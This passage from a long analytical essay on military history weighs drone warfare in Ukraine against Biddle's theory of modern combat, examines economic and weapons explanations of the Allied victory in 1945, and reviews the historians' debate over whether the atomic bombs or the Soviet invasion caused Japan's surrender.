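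An article in Small Wars Journal calls drones "tactically effective, but strategically indecisive" because they cannot control ground, and War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, published a similar argument. But a weapon that stops the enemy from taking ground affects who controls it, and denying Russia a victory is a strategic result for Ukraine.

The two camps agree more than one would expect from their labels. Zagorodnyuk says that a drone's apparent precision comes from the network that finds the target. He also attributes the success of simple drones to large-scale production, integration and constant revision, and says that Ukraine still needs artillery and armour. Many brigades have their own workshops, and a change that works at the front can reach other units within weeks. In February 2026 Ukraine managed to restrict Russia's use of the Starlink satellite service on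 its long-range drones. Pilots who rely on a satellite link cannot steer even a good drone without it.

These are specific links in an integrated military system. Among the sceptics, CSIS sees drones mainly as working alongside existing forces and extending what they can do, and notes that defences against drones are improving quickly. Bolton and Nagl (2026), in *Innovation and Adaptation*, conclude that each year of the war has reinforced the principles of mission command, which means giving subordinates a goal and letting them decide how to reach it.

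### The front at the end of 2026

By early December 2026 the Russian offensive had nearly stopped. According to Meduza's *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle* (2026), a Russian attempt to break through in the Donbas that autumn, centred on the town of Dobropillia, had so far failed. To the north-east, a methodical Ukrainian offensive had pushed one Russian army back 12 to 15 kilometres over several months.

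The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, publishes monthly estimates of the territory that changes hands. It found that Russia lost more territory than it gained in September (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Russian advances drop to negative rates in September amid heavy frontline losses*, 2026). The same happened in October, according to Cole's *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war* (2026). For November the institute found a net Russian gain of just under 20 square kilometres, while Ukraine estimated 68,104 Russian casualties that month (Smart and Pfarrer, *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*, 2026). An analyst's newsletter, Jomini of the West's *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (2026), instead counted six consecutive weeks of net Russian territorial losses up to 30 November, probably because it uses a different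 map of the front line. It judged that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas had very likely run out of strength, but with only moderate confidence, because Russia was still gaining territory near Dobropillia and Kharkiv and the ground was beginning to freeze.

These results resemble those of the Somme in 1916. i24NEWS's *Russian forces make minimal gains despite record casualties, missile launches in July* (2026) gives the institute's figure of 1,132 Russian casualties for each square kilometre seized that month. On the Somme, the British and French suffered roughly 620,000 casualties for about 300 square kilometres, or about 2,000 for each. However, the ratio depends heavily on whether lost ground is subtracted from gains. In November Russia took or consolidated almost 200 square kilometres but lost ground elsewhere, so it suffered about 350 casualties per square kilometre of gross gain,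 or about 3,400 per square kilometre of net gain.

The resemblance supports Biddle's claim that new weapons produce familiar results, but it does not refute the case for a revolution, because Zagorodnyuk also expects a slow front. He thinks drones favour the defence. The reasons for Ukraine's improvement in 2026 are better evidence. An analyst in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* partly credits better use of drones, but gives much more weight to combining them with infantry and artillery, which has reduced Ukrainian casualties and let brigades recover their strength. The analyst also says that Russian units are getting worse. Biddle would expect this, since both sides have drones and the side that coordinates its weapons better is doing better. *How Ukraine Put Russia on the Backfoot* (Kofman, Massicot and Evans, 2026) gives more weight to the drones themselves, which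 Ukraine now uses at every range. Part of the drones' effect comes from strikes on Russian oil plants more than 1,000 kilometres from the border, which a theory of land combat does not cover.

### What would count against Biddle

The clearest evidence against his theory would be that drones killed careful, well-coordinated troops about as fast as careless ones. Loss records for individual units on the same part of the front could show this, but neither army publishes them. RUSI's account suggests that skill still matters.

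Biddle conceded that a technology that could see everything would overturn the modern system, and drones have come closer to that than anything before them. Yet pairs of Russian soldiers still get through, and Ukrainian infantry hold positions within reach of thousands of drones, so hiding works at least some of the time.

Attacks are harder for Biddle to explain, because his comparisons of losses mostly concern survival. Ukraine's offensive near Lyman, among the most successful of 2026, advanced 12 to 15 kilometres in several months, about the pace of the Somme. By 1918 the new methods had made attacks much faster. Biddle can answer that deep defences have always slowed good attackers, and that neither army has enough trained troops for a large combined-arms attack. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* describes units experimenting with such attacks under drones,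 and warns NATO against simply copying Ukrainian units whose methods suit a long defence. If well-trained forces with good jamming, artillery and drones of their own still cannot break through a shallow defence, his answer will be wrong. Until someone tries this on a large scale, the war is better evidence for his account of how armies survive new weapons than for his account of how they attack.

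Ground robots could pose a different problem for the sceptics, most of whom assume that only infantry can take and hold ground. An article from the Hoover Institution reports that by mid-2026 Ukrainian ground robots, which typically cost about $24,000 each, were carrying out thousands of missions a month, and that Ukraine was increasingly using armed ones to take and hold ground. An army that could do this mainly with robots would have much less need for the methods that keep soldiers alive under fire, but it would still have to hide its machines, supply them and coordinate them with its other forces.

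## Production, supply and weapons in the Allied victory of 1945

Drones matter in Ukraine partly because factories build them by the million, but neither Russia nor Ukraine publishes full production figures. Such figures exist for the Second World War, and some historians conclude from them that the larger economies were bound to win once they had time to arm. Others think the Allies could have lost with the same factories, or that historians have mostly focused on the wrong weapons.

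### The larger economies

*The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) compares the gross domestic product (GDP) of the great powers, the value of everything each produced in a year. The table gives Allied GDP as a multiple of Axis GDP, and Soviet GDP as a multiple of Germany's. The last column is a rough comparison of how much of their GDP the two sides put into the war, calculated from the same figures by multiplying each country's GDP by the share that went to war, leaving out France.

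| Year | Allied to Axis GDP | Soviet to German GDP | Allied to Axis military spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 2.4 | 1.0 | – |
| 1939 | 2.3 | 1.0 | – |
| 1940 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1941 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 1942 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 1943 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 1944 | 3.1 | 0.8 | – |
| 1945 | 5.0 | 1.1 | – |

The gap in weapons was wider than the gap in GDP. Harrison's production figures for 1942 to 1944 are as follows.

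| Country | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Combat aircraft | Major warships |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 86,000 | 153,100 | 6,755 |
| Britain | 20,700 | 61,600 | 651 |
| Soviet Union | 77,500 | 84,800 | 55 |
| **Allies** | **184,200** | **299,500** | **7,461** |
| Germany | 35,200 | 65,000 | 703 (all submarines) |
| Italy | 2,000 | 8,900 | 218 |
| Japan | 2,400 | 40,700 | 438 |
| **Axis** | **39,600** | **114,600** | **1,359** |

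The Allies built 4.7 tanks, 2.6 aircraft and 5.5 warships for every one the Axis built. By 1944 they also had almost twice as many people in uniform. Harrison concludes that economics decided the outcome from 1942 onwards.

### Why the ratio does not explain 1940 to 1942

Germany and Japan made nearly all their conquests while the GDP ratio stood at about two to one against them. The ratio is this high partly because Harrison counts the United States and the Soviet Union as Allies throughout, although neither was fighting Germany before June 1941. In the first half of 1941, Britain faced Germany, Austria, Italy and occupied France, whose combined GDP was about twice its own.

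That comparison is too gloomy, because Britain could draw on its empire and buy from overseas. In *The Economics of the Second World War*, edited by Broadberry and Harrison, the historian David Edgerton points out that Britain led the world in building both aircraft and warships in 1940. The economist Geoffrey Crowther estimated at the time the national income of Britain and its dominions at 40 units against 55 for all of Nazi Europe, and he expected Britain to win.

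A large economy also takes time to arm. The United States spent 2 per cent of its national income on its armed forces in 1940 and 11 per cent in 1941, while Germany spent 40 and then 52 per cent. In 1940 the Allies had hardly any lead in military spending, even counting the United States and the Soviet Union, which were still neutral. The lead reached two to one only in 1942. Harrison attributes the early Axis victories to surprise, speed and skill in concentrating forces. He thinks they stopped largely because of Axis military failures and the Allies' ability to delay defeat. His economic explanation of the 1945 victory therefore depends on a military explanation of why Britain and the Soviet Union, unlike France in 1940, were still fighting in 1942.

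The Eastern front is a harder case for the economic explanation. In 1942 the Soviet economy was two-thirds the size of Germany's, and both countries devoted a little over 60 per cent of their output to the war. Yet Soviet factories built 24,400 tanks to Germany's 6,200, and 21,700 combat aircraft to Germany's 11,600. Harrison attributes the difference to production methods. Soviet plants made a few standard designs in enormous runs, while German industry relied on small firms, skilled craftsmen and constant product improvements.

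Allied aid also helped the Soviet Union, adding about 5 per cent to its GDP in 1942 and 10 per cent in each of the next two years. In *Economic warfare and the battlefield on the Eastern front, 1941-1945*, Harrison (2024) argues that the margin in 1942 was so thin that without this aid the Soviet Union would most likely have lost the war in the East in 1943.

### What Germany could not get

Conquest narrowed the Allies' economic lead less than the prewar output of the captured territory suggested. By 1942 the Axis held so much territory that, measured by prewar output, the Allied lead had shrunk to 1.3 to one. But the conquered economies, though together about twice the size of Germany's, paid for less than 30 per cent of German war spending.

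According to Gordon's (2009) review, the main theme of the historian Adam Tooze's *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) is that Germany was short of nearly everything at once, and that each shortage made the others worse. The Germans confiscated food in France and left its farmers almost without fuel, and between 1938 and 1941 the French harvest fell by half. Hungry miners dug less coal, which reduced steel production. Britain gained far more from friendly countries than Germany did from those it conquered. By the end of 1941, Britain had received 5,000 aircraft from the United States, while Germany had obtained 78 from France and the Netherlands. In 1942, despite the U-boats, Britain imported more than five times as much oil from the United States as Germany did from Romania.

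Supply also limited the invasion of the Soviet Union. The German system could support an advance of about 500 kilometres, because over that distance the fuel lorries burned as much fuel as they could deliver. The planners assumed that the Red Army would collapse before the limit mattered. Tooze therefore blames supply for the failure to take Moscow, rather than Hitler's decision in August 1941 to send tanks south to Kiev, which many accounts treat as the great mistake of the campaign.

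Tooze disagrees here with Richard Overy, whose *Why the Allies Won* (1995) puts more weight on waste. Overy argues that Germany made too many types of weapon to too high a standard until Albert Speer became armaments minister in 1942 and output soared. More recent research has weakened this account. In *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II*, Scherner and Streb (2016) revised the production figures and found no break in 1942. They attribute the "miracle" to manipulation by Speer and his statisticians. In *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom*, Ristuccia and Tooze (2013) found that German and American metalworking plants used similar types of machine in different proportions, which also weakens Harrison's contrast between craftsmen and assembly lines.

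Shortages can't be the whole answer, though, because the Soviet Union built far more tanks with less than half of Germany's steel. Germany may have built fewer because it was putting most of its effort into something other than tanks.

### Where the weapons went

In *How the War Was Won* (2015), the historian Phillips Payson O'Brien begins with what each country paid for, because he thinks historians have paid too much attention to land battles. *World War II*, a review of the book by Harrison (2015), sets O'Brien's figures beside comparable Soviet ones. Air and naval weapons and equipment made up 83 per cent of Japan's munitions output in 1944, and between 65 and 74 per cent of Germany's, Britain's and America's at about the same time. Only the Soviet Union, at 33 per cent, spent mainly on its army. In July 1944, with enemy armies closing in on Germany from both sides, aircraft still made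 up 48 per cent of its munitions output, and tanks and other armoured vehicles 8 per cent.

O'Brien finds that much of this equipment never reached a battle. Allied ships, submarines and aircraft prevented some of it from being built by keeping raw materials from reaching the factories. O'Brien thinks this worked better than bombing the factories, at least until 1944. Even so, he calculates that bombing held German aircraft production about 10 per cent below plan in the second half of 1943.

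Other weapons were built but lost on the way to the front. Between November 1942 and June 1944 the Japanese navy lost 2,754 aircraft in combat and 5,889 outside it, or 68 per cent of the total, according to Alexander, in a review of *How the War Was Won* for the Royal Air Force's journal. American attacks on tankers contributed to the losses outside combat. They left Japan short of fuel, so it cut the training flights on which pilots learned to navigate, and tested new engines only briefly on the ground. Japan had also lost most of the aircraft carriers that used to deliver planes to distant bases, so half-trained pilots had to fly them there from island to island. *Your Book Review* (2024), an essay on O'Brien's book, reports that on one leg of the route 5 per cent of the aircraft that took off never arrived.

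Battle destroyed only the equipment that was left, and O'Brien's best-known example is Kursk, the largest tank battle of the war. The Germans lost about 350 armoured vehicles in its ten most intense days, in July 1943. Their factories built more than 12,000 that year, so they needed ten or eleven days to replace the loss. It amounted to about 2.9 per cent of the year's armoured vehicles. These made up only about 7 per cent of all German munitions by value, so the loss was about 0.2 per cent of the year's munitions. O'Brien gives the 0.2 per cent figure in his summary for VoxEU, an economics site, where it is easy to misread as a share of tank production.

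The same numbers can also make Kursk look important. If the Germans had kept losing tanks at the Kursk rate for a year, they would have lost almost 12,800, more than they built. In the two months around the battle they lost 1,331 armoured vehicles on the whole Eastern front, about two-thirds of what their factories made in that time. Land fighting did use up most of Germany's new tanks, but it looks cheap in O'Brien's accounts because Germany spent so little on tanks.

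### Soldiers, territory and the air war

O'Brien's accounts also leave out people. By Harrison's count, the battle of Stalingrad cost Germany 2,000 tanks, 10,000 guns and 800,000 men. German factories could replace the tanks and guns, but Germany could not replace the soldiers because it had already called up nearly all its young men for the 1941 invasion. Harrison adds that aircraft need airfields and factories need land, so somebody has to take and hold territory. Alexander makes the same point about the Pacific, where American heavy bombers could reach Japan only after troops had captured the Mariana Islands.

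Harrison reasons from economics that a sensible government moves steel from tanks to ships until the last tonne is equally useful in either. If every government did so, he argues, no single input was decisive and the war "was decided everywhere at once". This reasoning holds for the last tonne, but a weapon is decisive if the outcome would have been different without any of it. Britain could have managed with slightly fewer ships, but would have starved with none. By that test, more than one thing can be decisive, and merchant shipping and the Red Army probably both were for the defeat of Germany by 1945.

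The air war and the land war also made each other more effective. From 1942 Germany kept more fighters in the west and over its own cities than in the east, and by 1944 it was making as much anti-aircraft equipment as it had made armaments of every kind in 1941. The Red Army therefore met fewer German aircraft and guns. In turn, most of the German army was in the east and could not defend France when British and American troops landed there. O'Brien argues persuasively that the bombers contributed far more than is usually recognised in accounts of the Eastern front. His stronger claim, that the land battles hardly mattered, follows only if we give no weight to the soldiers lost in them.

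### Turning output into fighting power

Overy had raised a different objection to economic explanations twenty years before O'Brien's book. He accepted that the Allies had more of nearly everything by 1943 but denied that this made victory certain. He concluded that the Allies won because "they turned their economic strength into effective fighting power" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews, 1996) and because their people were willing to go on fighting. He thought that without the reforms the Allied forces made in the middle of the war, their later advantage in numbers "would have availed little" (quoted in the blog post *Richard Overy, Why the Allies Won*, 2008).

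His best case is the Red Army. It began the war with huge tank and air forces and lost almost all of them in 1941, along with more than five million soldiers killed or captured in six months. Overy (2011), in *World War Two*, describes how the Soviets rebuilt their tank and air armies on the German model, improved their communications, partly with American and British telephone equipment, and trained officers and men to show more initiative. In the autumn of 1942 Stalin reduced the power of the political commissars who had supervised his generals, and let the General Staff plan operations. That November the Red Army surrounded the German Sixth Army at Stalingrad.

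Biddle's theory predicts much the same thing, since it holds that greater numbers help an army only if it can keep its forces alive. The Soviet army of 1941 and the British at Goodwood in 1944 fit the theory well. Over several years, however, an army that survives its first defeats can learn, and its country's factory output then begins to matter.

It is hard to say how much of the Soviet recovery came from reform, because the reforms and the surge in tank production happened in the same year. The effect of morale is even harder to judge, since historians already know who won. Overy himself does not always separate these causes from material ones. The Wilson Quarterly's *Victory Under Scrutiny* criticized him for returning to material determinism in his account of the Americans, whose troops relied on an overwhelming supply of everything.

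One comparison suggests that numbers and skill were partly interchangeable. The western Allies built up an advantage of about three to one in the west and the Pacific before their main offensives, while Harrison judges that the Red Army could beat the Germans with a smaller advantage because it fought better. Winning with a smaller advantage in equipment also meant losing far more men than the Germans did.

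### Radar

Britain had about twenty coastal radar stations when the war began, and they could detect high-flying bombers more than 100 kilometres away. In the summer of 1940 this warning let Fighter Command keep its aircraft on the ground until a raid was coming, instead of wearing out pilots and engines on patrol.

The radar worked because the Air Force had built a network to act on its sightings. The stations telephoned their sightings to a central room, where staff compared them and removed errors. Controllers then sent squadrons up and guided them by radio. Since the coastal stations faced out to sea, some 30,000 volunteers with binoculars tracked the raiders inland. Germany also had good radar in 1940 but no comparable network.

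The American army had a working radar in Hawaii on the morning of 7 December 1941. Its operators saw the Japanese aircraft about 50 minutes before the first bombs fell on Pearl Harbor and reported them by telephone. Nobody at the post that received the call had the means to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. The officer who answered assumed they were American bombers due from California and told the operators not to worry.

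It is less clear whether radar was decisive for Britain's survival in 1940. O'Brien thinks the air battle was never very close, because the British were fighting over their own country and could recover pilots who baled out. If so, Britain would have suffered much heavier losses without radar but might still have won.

### Codebreaking

By 1945 nearly 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the centre of British codebreaking. Their most important contribution was probably in the Atlantic, where reading U-boat signals let the navy steer convoys around the submarines. Harry Hinsley, who worked there and later wrote the official history of British wartime intelligence, thought codebreaking had shortened the war by at least two years. He was estimating when the Allies would have won without it, and the estimate is doubtful because the atomic bomb would have been ready in August 1945 in any case.

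Knowing the enemy's position or plans was not enough to stop him. In May 1941 the British commander on Crete received decoded German plans for the airborne invasion but still lost the island. Codebreakers could not read the U-boats' cipher for most of 1942. They broke it again that December, yet U-boats sank more than 100 merchant ships in March 1943. In May the Germans lost 41 U-boats, a fifth of those in operation. Alexander attributes the change to better escorts, aircraft carriers and patrol aircraft, new sensors and weapons, and faster convoys. With more of these, the Allies could attack the submarines they found instead of just avoiding them.

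Each side could break the other's codes, and for much of this period the Germans were reading the cipher that the Allies used to direct the convoys.

### The long-range escort fighter

On 14 October 1943, 291 American bombers set out for the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt, beyond the range of their escorts, and 60 did not return. No air force could sustain such losses. According to Harrison's tables, the P-51B Mustang, which arrived in Britain late that year, had a range of 3,600 kilometres, compared with about 1,400 for the Spitfire IX and just over 800 for the main German single-engined fighters. It cost around $50,000, perhaps a quarter of the price of a heavy bomber.

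In 1944 Allied bomber losses fell to an average of 1.4 per cent per sortie. At that rate about 70 per cent of bombers would survive 25 missions, compared with only 28 per cent at a loss rate of 5 per cent.

The Mustang's performance at altitude came from a British engine, and much of its range from disposable fuel tanks. Its effectiveness also depended on a change of tactics early in 1944, when American commanders stopped tying their fighters closely to the bombers and let them hunt German aircraft. The German fighters had to take off because the bombers were attacking targets vital to Germany, which from May included the plants that made fuel from coal. German production of aviation fuel fell from about 175,000 tonnes in April to less than 10,000 in September. As a result, new German pilots got less training and were easier to shoot down, which made further raids on the fuel plants safer.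 Alexander reports that the German air force lost an average of 73 per cent of its fighter strength each month in 1944, with half of the losses occurring outside combat.

The escort fighter has perhaps the best claim of any Allied device to have been decisive in a particular campaign, the daylight bombing of Germany in 1944. But American fighters older than the Mustang, fitted with larger fuel tanks, flew most of the escorts in the big raids of February 1944, so even that campaign did not depend on the Mustang alone.

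### The V-2

The V-2, a rocket 14 metres tall, was the most advanced weapon any country used in the war before August 1945. It carried about a tonne of explosive roughly 300 kilometres and came down faster than sound, so nobody could intercept it or hear it coming. Germany fired more than 3,000 of them between September 1944 and March 1945, mostly at London and Antwerp, and killed several thousand people. The rockets killed fewer British civilians than the number of prisoners who died building them, many in an underground factory in the Harz mountains.

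Three thousand rockets delivered about 3,000 tonnes of explosive in 200 days, or about 15 tonnes a day. Three Lancaster bombers could carry more than that daily average in one trip, and most Lancasters came back to fly again. On 12 March 1945 British bombers dropped well over 4,000 tonnes of bombs on Dortmund in a single raid.

O'Brien estimates that the V-2 cost Germany as much as all the armoured vehicles it built during the war, which is probably too high. A common estimate for the army's rocket programme is 2 billion marks. If the roughly 46,000 tanks and self-propelled guns Germany built had cost that much in total, each would have cost about 43,000 marks, but a Panzer IV cost about 100,000. Another comparison in *Your Book Review* is more plausible, that the rocket cost about as much as the American atomic bomb project relative to the size of each economy.

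The V-2's main fault was that it usually landed several kilometres from its target, so it could hit a large city but not a particular dock or factory. Better aim would have required better guidance and a way to find out where earlier rockets had fallen. By then German reconnaissance aircraft could hardly fly over England, and the agents reporting from London were working for the British and sent false locations. Antwerp was a sensible target because the Allied armies depended on its port for supplies, but the port kept working.

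Supply also held the rocket back. Each launch used almost five tonnes of liquid oxygen, which boils away in storage, and nearly four tonnes of alcohol. Both had to reach mobile launch crews by rail and road under Allied air attack. A tonne of ordinary explosive was too small a load for such an expensive rocket. With an atomic warhead, an error of a few kilometres would have mattered much less, but Germany was far from building one.

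The strongest argument for Germany's "vengeance weapons" is that they distracted the Allies. British and American aircraft dropped more bombs to counter the V-1 and V-2 than to support their armies in Normandy. But much of this effort went against the V-1, a small pilotless aircraft that was a better investment than the V-2 rocket because it cost a fraction as much.

Cancelling the V-2 might have gained Germany less than its cost would lead one to expect. The obvious alternative was to build more fighters, but by the autumn of 1944 Germany lacked the fuel to fly them and the time to train pilots. It built about 1,400 Me 262s, the first jet fighters to enter service, and lost around half of them outside combat.

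## Whether the atomic bomb made Japan surrender

The atomic bomb is the strongest candidate for a weapon that ended a war by itself. The United States dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki on 9 August, and the Japanese emperor announced Japan's surrender on the radio on 15 August. But the Soviet Union also attacked Japan on 9 August, hours before the second bomb fell. By then American ships and aircraft had cut off most of Japan's imports and burned most of its large cities. Historians still disagree about which of these events most influenced the few men in Tokyo who decided to surrender.

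### Japan in July 1945

Japan had already lost the war at sea and in the air. Submarines, aircraft and mines had sunk most of its merchant ships, so it could import hardly any oil and too little food. According to *What role did the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (Hasegawa, 2023), American bombers had attacked 67 cities and killed more than 300,000 civilians. The raid on Tokyo on the night of 9 March killed perhaps 100,000 people, more than the Nagasaki bomb did.

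American commanders had agreed in April to continue the blockade and bombing until November and then land troops on Kyushu, the southernmost main island. A landing near Tokyo would follow in March 1946. According to FPRI's *Ending the Pacific War* (2009), the commanders reasoned that no Japanese government had ever surrendered to a foreign power, and that no Japanese unit had surrendered during the Pacific war.

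The Japanese army expected the landing on Kyushu and was moving troops there to meet it. Its plan, called Ketsu-Go, was to kill so many Americans that Washington would offer better terms. Meanwhile the foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, was trying to end the war through the Soviet Union, which had a neutrality pact with Japan. On 12 July he told his ambassador in Moscow, Naotake Sato, to propose that the emperor send a special envoy. Stalin, who had promised the Americans in February that he would attack Japan, left the proposal unanswered.

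All six members of the Supreme War Council had to agree before they could take a decision to the emperor. Togo and the navy minister, Mitsumasa Yonai, wanted an early peace. The prime minister, Kantaro Suzuki, privately favoured peace but publicly called for war. The army minister, Korechika Anami, and the chiefs of the army and navy staffs, Yoshijiro Umezu and Soemu Toyoda, wanted to fight the battle on Kyushu first. All six insisted on preserving the *kokutai*, the national order centred on the emperor, but they had never agreed on what other terms to ask for, so Sato could not tell the Soviets what Japan wanted.

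### From the Potsdam Proclamation to the broadcast

On 26 July the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Proclamation, which demanded the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces and did not mention the emperor. Stalin had not signed it, so Togo still hoped for Soviet mediation. Suzuki took the proclamation as a sign of weakness. *Racing the Enemy Roundtable, Frank on Hasegawa* (2006) quotes him telling advisers that "if we hold firm, they will yield before we do". The United States had ordered the use of the atomic bombs the day before the proclamation.

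| Tokyo time | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 July | The Allies issue the Potsdam Proclamation |
| 28 July | Newspapers report that Suzuki will ignore it |
| 6 August, 08:15 | The Hiroshima bomb |
| 7 August, 13:30 | The emperor discusses the bomb with his closest adviser, Koichi Kido |
| 7 August, afternoon | The cabinet meets |
| 7 August, 15:40 | Togo cables Sato to press Moscow for an answer |
| 8 August, morning | Togo sees the emperor |
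| 8 August, 23:00 | The Soviet foreign minister hands Sato a declaration of war |
| 9 August, 00:00 | Soviet forces invade Manchuria |
| 9 August, about 04:00 | Tokyo learns of the war from a news agency |
| 9 August, about 10:30 | The Supreme War Council meets |
| 9 August, 11:02 | The Nagasaki bomb; the council hears of it about half an hour later |
| 9 August, 16:35 to 17:20 | Kido persuades the emperor to intervene |
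| 9 August, 23:50 | The first imperial conference opens |
| 10 August, about 02:30 | The emperor sides with Togo |
| 12 August | The American reply reaches Tokyo |
| 14 August, late morning | The emperor intervenes again and accepts the Allied terms |
| 15 August, 12:00 | Radio stations broadcast his announcement |

The council split three to three on 9 August. Togo, Suzuki and Yonai would accept the Potsdam Proclamation if Japan could keep the imperial house. Anami, Umezu and Toyoda also wanted no occupation, Japanese control of disarmament, and Japanese trials for war criminals. The emperor chose Togo's version, but another official had changed the wording to protect the emperor's "prerogatives", which included command of the armed forces. The Americans rejected this and said an Allied commander would have authority over the emperor. The quarrel in Tokyo resumed, and the emperor had to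 intervene a second time. Some officers attempted a coup that night to stop the surrender.

### The evidence for the bomb

Sadao Asada and Richard Frank have made the main case that the bomb was a greater shock than the Soviet attack. Hasegawa (2007), in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, sets out their evidence to dispute it. Much of it predates the Soviet attack. According to Asada, Togo told the cabinet on 7 August that the new weapon gave the army good grounds for ending the war, and proposed considering surrender on the Potsdam terms. Kido later recalled that on the same day the emperor said "we must bow to the inevitable" and wanted to end the war quickly, whatever happened to him. According to Togo, the emperor told him on 8 August that the new weapon made it less and less possible to continue the war. That evening Suzuki received a physicist's report that the bomb was atomic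 and ordered a council meeting for the next morning.

Asada adds that the bomb came as a complete surprise and threatened the home islands directly, whereas the army had been watching Soviet troops gather near Manchuria for months. The bomb also undermined the plan for Kyushu, which depended on fighting the Americans on the beaches. Suzuki testified in December 1945 that the council had expected a landing, but decided after the bomb that the Americans no longer needed one.

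The emperor's broadcast mentioned a "new and most cruel bomb" but not the Soviet Union. Soon afterwards he wrote privately to his son that Japan had lost because its forces underrated the British and Americans and put spirit above science. Frank finds this letter very telling because the emperor had little reason to mislead his son. However, the emperor was explaining why Japan lost the war, not why its government surrendered in mid-August.

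### Hasegawa's reading of the documents

Hasegawa argues that the Soviet attack mattered more, and that Asada and Frank read too much into nearly every document from before it.

The claim that Togo proposed surrender to the cabinet on 7 August comes from later testimony by Hisatsune Sakomizu, the cabinet secretary. Togo's memoirs do not mention such a proposal. He told a postwar interviewer only that he had reported American broadcasts threatening more bombs, and that the army had wanted to wait for its own investigators. Sakomizu himself said the cabinet agreed to protest through the Red Cross that the weapon was illegal. In *Tsuyoshi Hasegawa vs. Sadao Asada*, an exchange of letters, Asada replies that he trusts the archivist who edited the Foreign Ministry's documents and could presumably have asked Togo. This answer is weak because nobody has produced a record of what the archivist heard.

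Togo's telegram to Sato, sent more than 31 hours after the Hiroshima bomb, is Hasegawa's best evidence. Togo called the situation more and more pressing and told Sato to "do your best once more to obtain their reply immediately". The foreign minister was still trying to end the war through Moscow. The telegram does not show what he would have done if Moscow had refused or stayed silent, and Hasegawa accepts that the bomb may have caused its urgency.

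Hasegawa also distrusts Kido's memory of what the emperor said on 7 August. In his diary for that day, Kido wrote only that the emperor gave his views and asked questions. He gave the fuller version in testimony in 1949, when he was trying to present the emperor as the man who had saved his people. On 30 July the emperor had been most concerned about the safety of the sacred objects that symbolised his dynasty.

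The argument about 8 August depends partly on words that Asada added to the emperor's statement. The emperor spoke of not missing a chance to end the war by bargaining, and Asada inserted "with the Allied powers" in brackets. Hasegawa points out that Japan was then bargaining only with the Soviet Union. But he also reports, in a footnote, that Togo told an interviewer he had advised the emperor that day to accept the Potsdam terms. Togo became vague when asked whether he had meant accepting them through Moscow. Even so, his account supports Asada more than Hasegawa's main text suggests.

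Sakomizu wrote two memoirs that disagree about the night of 8 August. In the 1973 version, which Asada uses, Suzuki says he will give his views on ending the war the next day, now that he knows the bomb was atomic. News of the Soviet attack arrives at about one. In the 1964 version, Sakomizu prepares for the meetings until two and hears the news at three. The journalist who telephoned him remembered calling at four, so Hasegawa considers the earlier memoir more reliable. Hasegawa thinks Suzuki still hoped for Soviet mediation that night, and cites a biography in which Suzuki makes up his mind only after the invasion. However, in both memoirs Suzuki wants to discuss ending the war before he knows about the Soviet attack, which is evidence that the bomb had influenced him even if Hasegawa is right about the times.

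The council had not met in the three days after Hiroshima, partly because some of its military members had other engagements, but it met within hours of the news from Manchuria. Hasegawa takes this difference in timing as a measure of how alarming each event was. Sakomizu had already been arranging a meeting for that morning, which weakens the contrast somewhat, although Hasegawa says the council needed a new summons.

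Hasegawa also disputes what the emperor said at the first imperial conference. The emperor mentions the atomic bomb in only one record, which comes from Anami's brother-in-law, who was not in the room. In History News Network's *Response to Critics of My Book*, Hasegawa notes that five men who were present left accounts that do not include the remark. Frank answers that the brother-in-law was in constant contact with Anami and that Japan's official military history accepts his diary. On 17 August the emperor issued a statement to his soldiers and sailors that gave Soviet entry as a reason to stop fighting and did not mention the bomb. Frank thinks the emperor chose the argument most likely to persuade commanders in China and South-East Asia, who had said they would not obey. The emperor may likewise have cited the bomb in the broadcast because it was the reason civilians would most readily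 accept.

Hasegawa does not claim that the Soviet attack was a "knock-out punch" either. The council remained divided after the attack and both bombs. In his account, a small group of officials who feared the Soviet Union more than further bombs got the emperor to impose peace. If the war went on, Stalin might occupy part of Japan and abolish the throne. Suzuki reportedly said on 13 August that Japan had to settle while it could still deal with the United States, or the Soviets would take Hokkaido, the northernmost main island. This is strong evidence if he said it, but the report comes from a popular history that cites no source.

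### Why the army gave in

Frank mainly objects that Hasegawa explains the politicians' decisions better than those of the generals, who could have blocked a surrender. Togo's last hope was Soviet mediation, while the army's was the expected battle on Kyushu. Frank cites the Japanese historian Kazutoshi Hando's view that the Soviet attack ended the politicians' hope and the atomic bombs ended the army's. If this is right, either event alone would have left one group with a reason to continue the war.

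Ward Wilson, a writer on nuclear weapons, disagrees in *The Winning Weapon?* (2007). He argues that both plans could still have worked after Hiroshima but not after the Soviets invaded. Some officers supported this view after the war. Toyoda told American interrogators that Soviet entry had made any reasonable plan of operations impossible and had done more than the bombs to hasten surrender.

The generals' response on 9 and 10 August suggests that Soviet entry did not persuade them to surrender. The army's deputy chief of staff, Torashiro Kawabe, had pressed hard to keep the Soviets neutral and was plainly shocked by their attack. Yet in his diary for 9 August he proposed martial law and a military government so that Japan could fight on. Umezu told the emperor that Soviet entry was unfavourable but no reason to give up the decisive battle. Frank thinks this was a rational judgement, because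 the 1.6 million Soviet troops in the Far East had very few ships. They could overrun Manchuria but could land only small forces of light infantry in Japan. A Japanese garrison came close to destroying one such landing force in the Kuril Islands. Hokkaido was more exposed, and Frank has rated the chances of a Soviet landing there as very good, but losing it would not have prevented a battle on Kyushu.

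The army did not admit that the bomb had ruined its plan either. In a report prepared for parliament in September 1945, it argued that atomic bombs would be very hard to use on a battlefield where the two sides were close together. But the Nagasaki bomb may have shaken Anami. That morning he had told the council not to assume there would be more atomic bombs, but in the afternoon, after the news from Nagasaki, he told the cabinet that the Americans might have more than a hundred and that Tokyo might be next. Frank considers this a sign that the second bomb mattered. Hasegawa replies that nobody changed sides because of it, and Anami kept resisting until 14 August.

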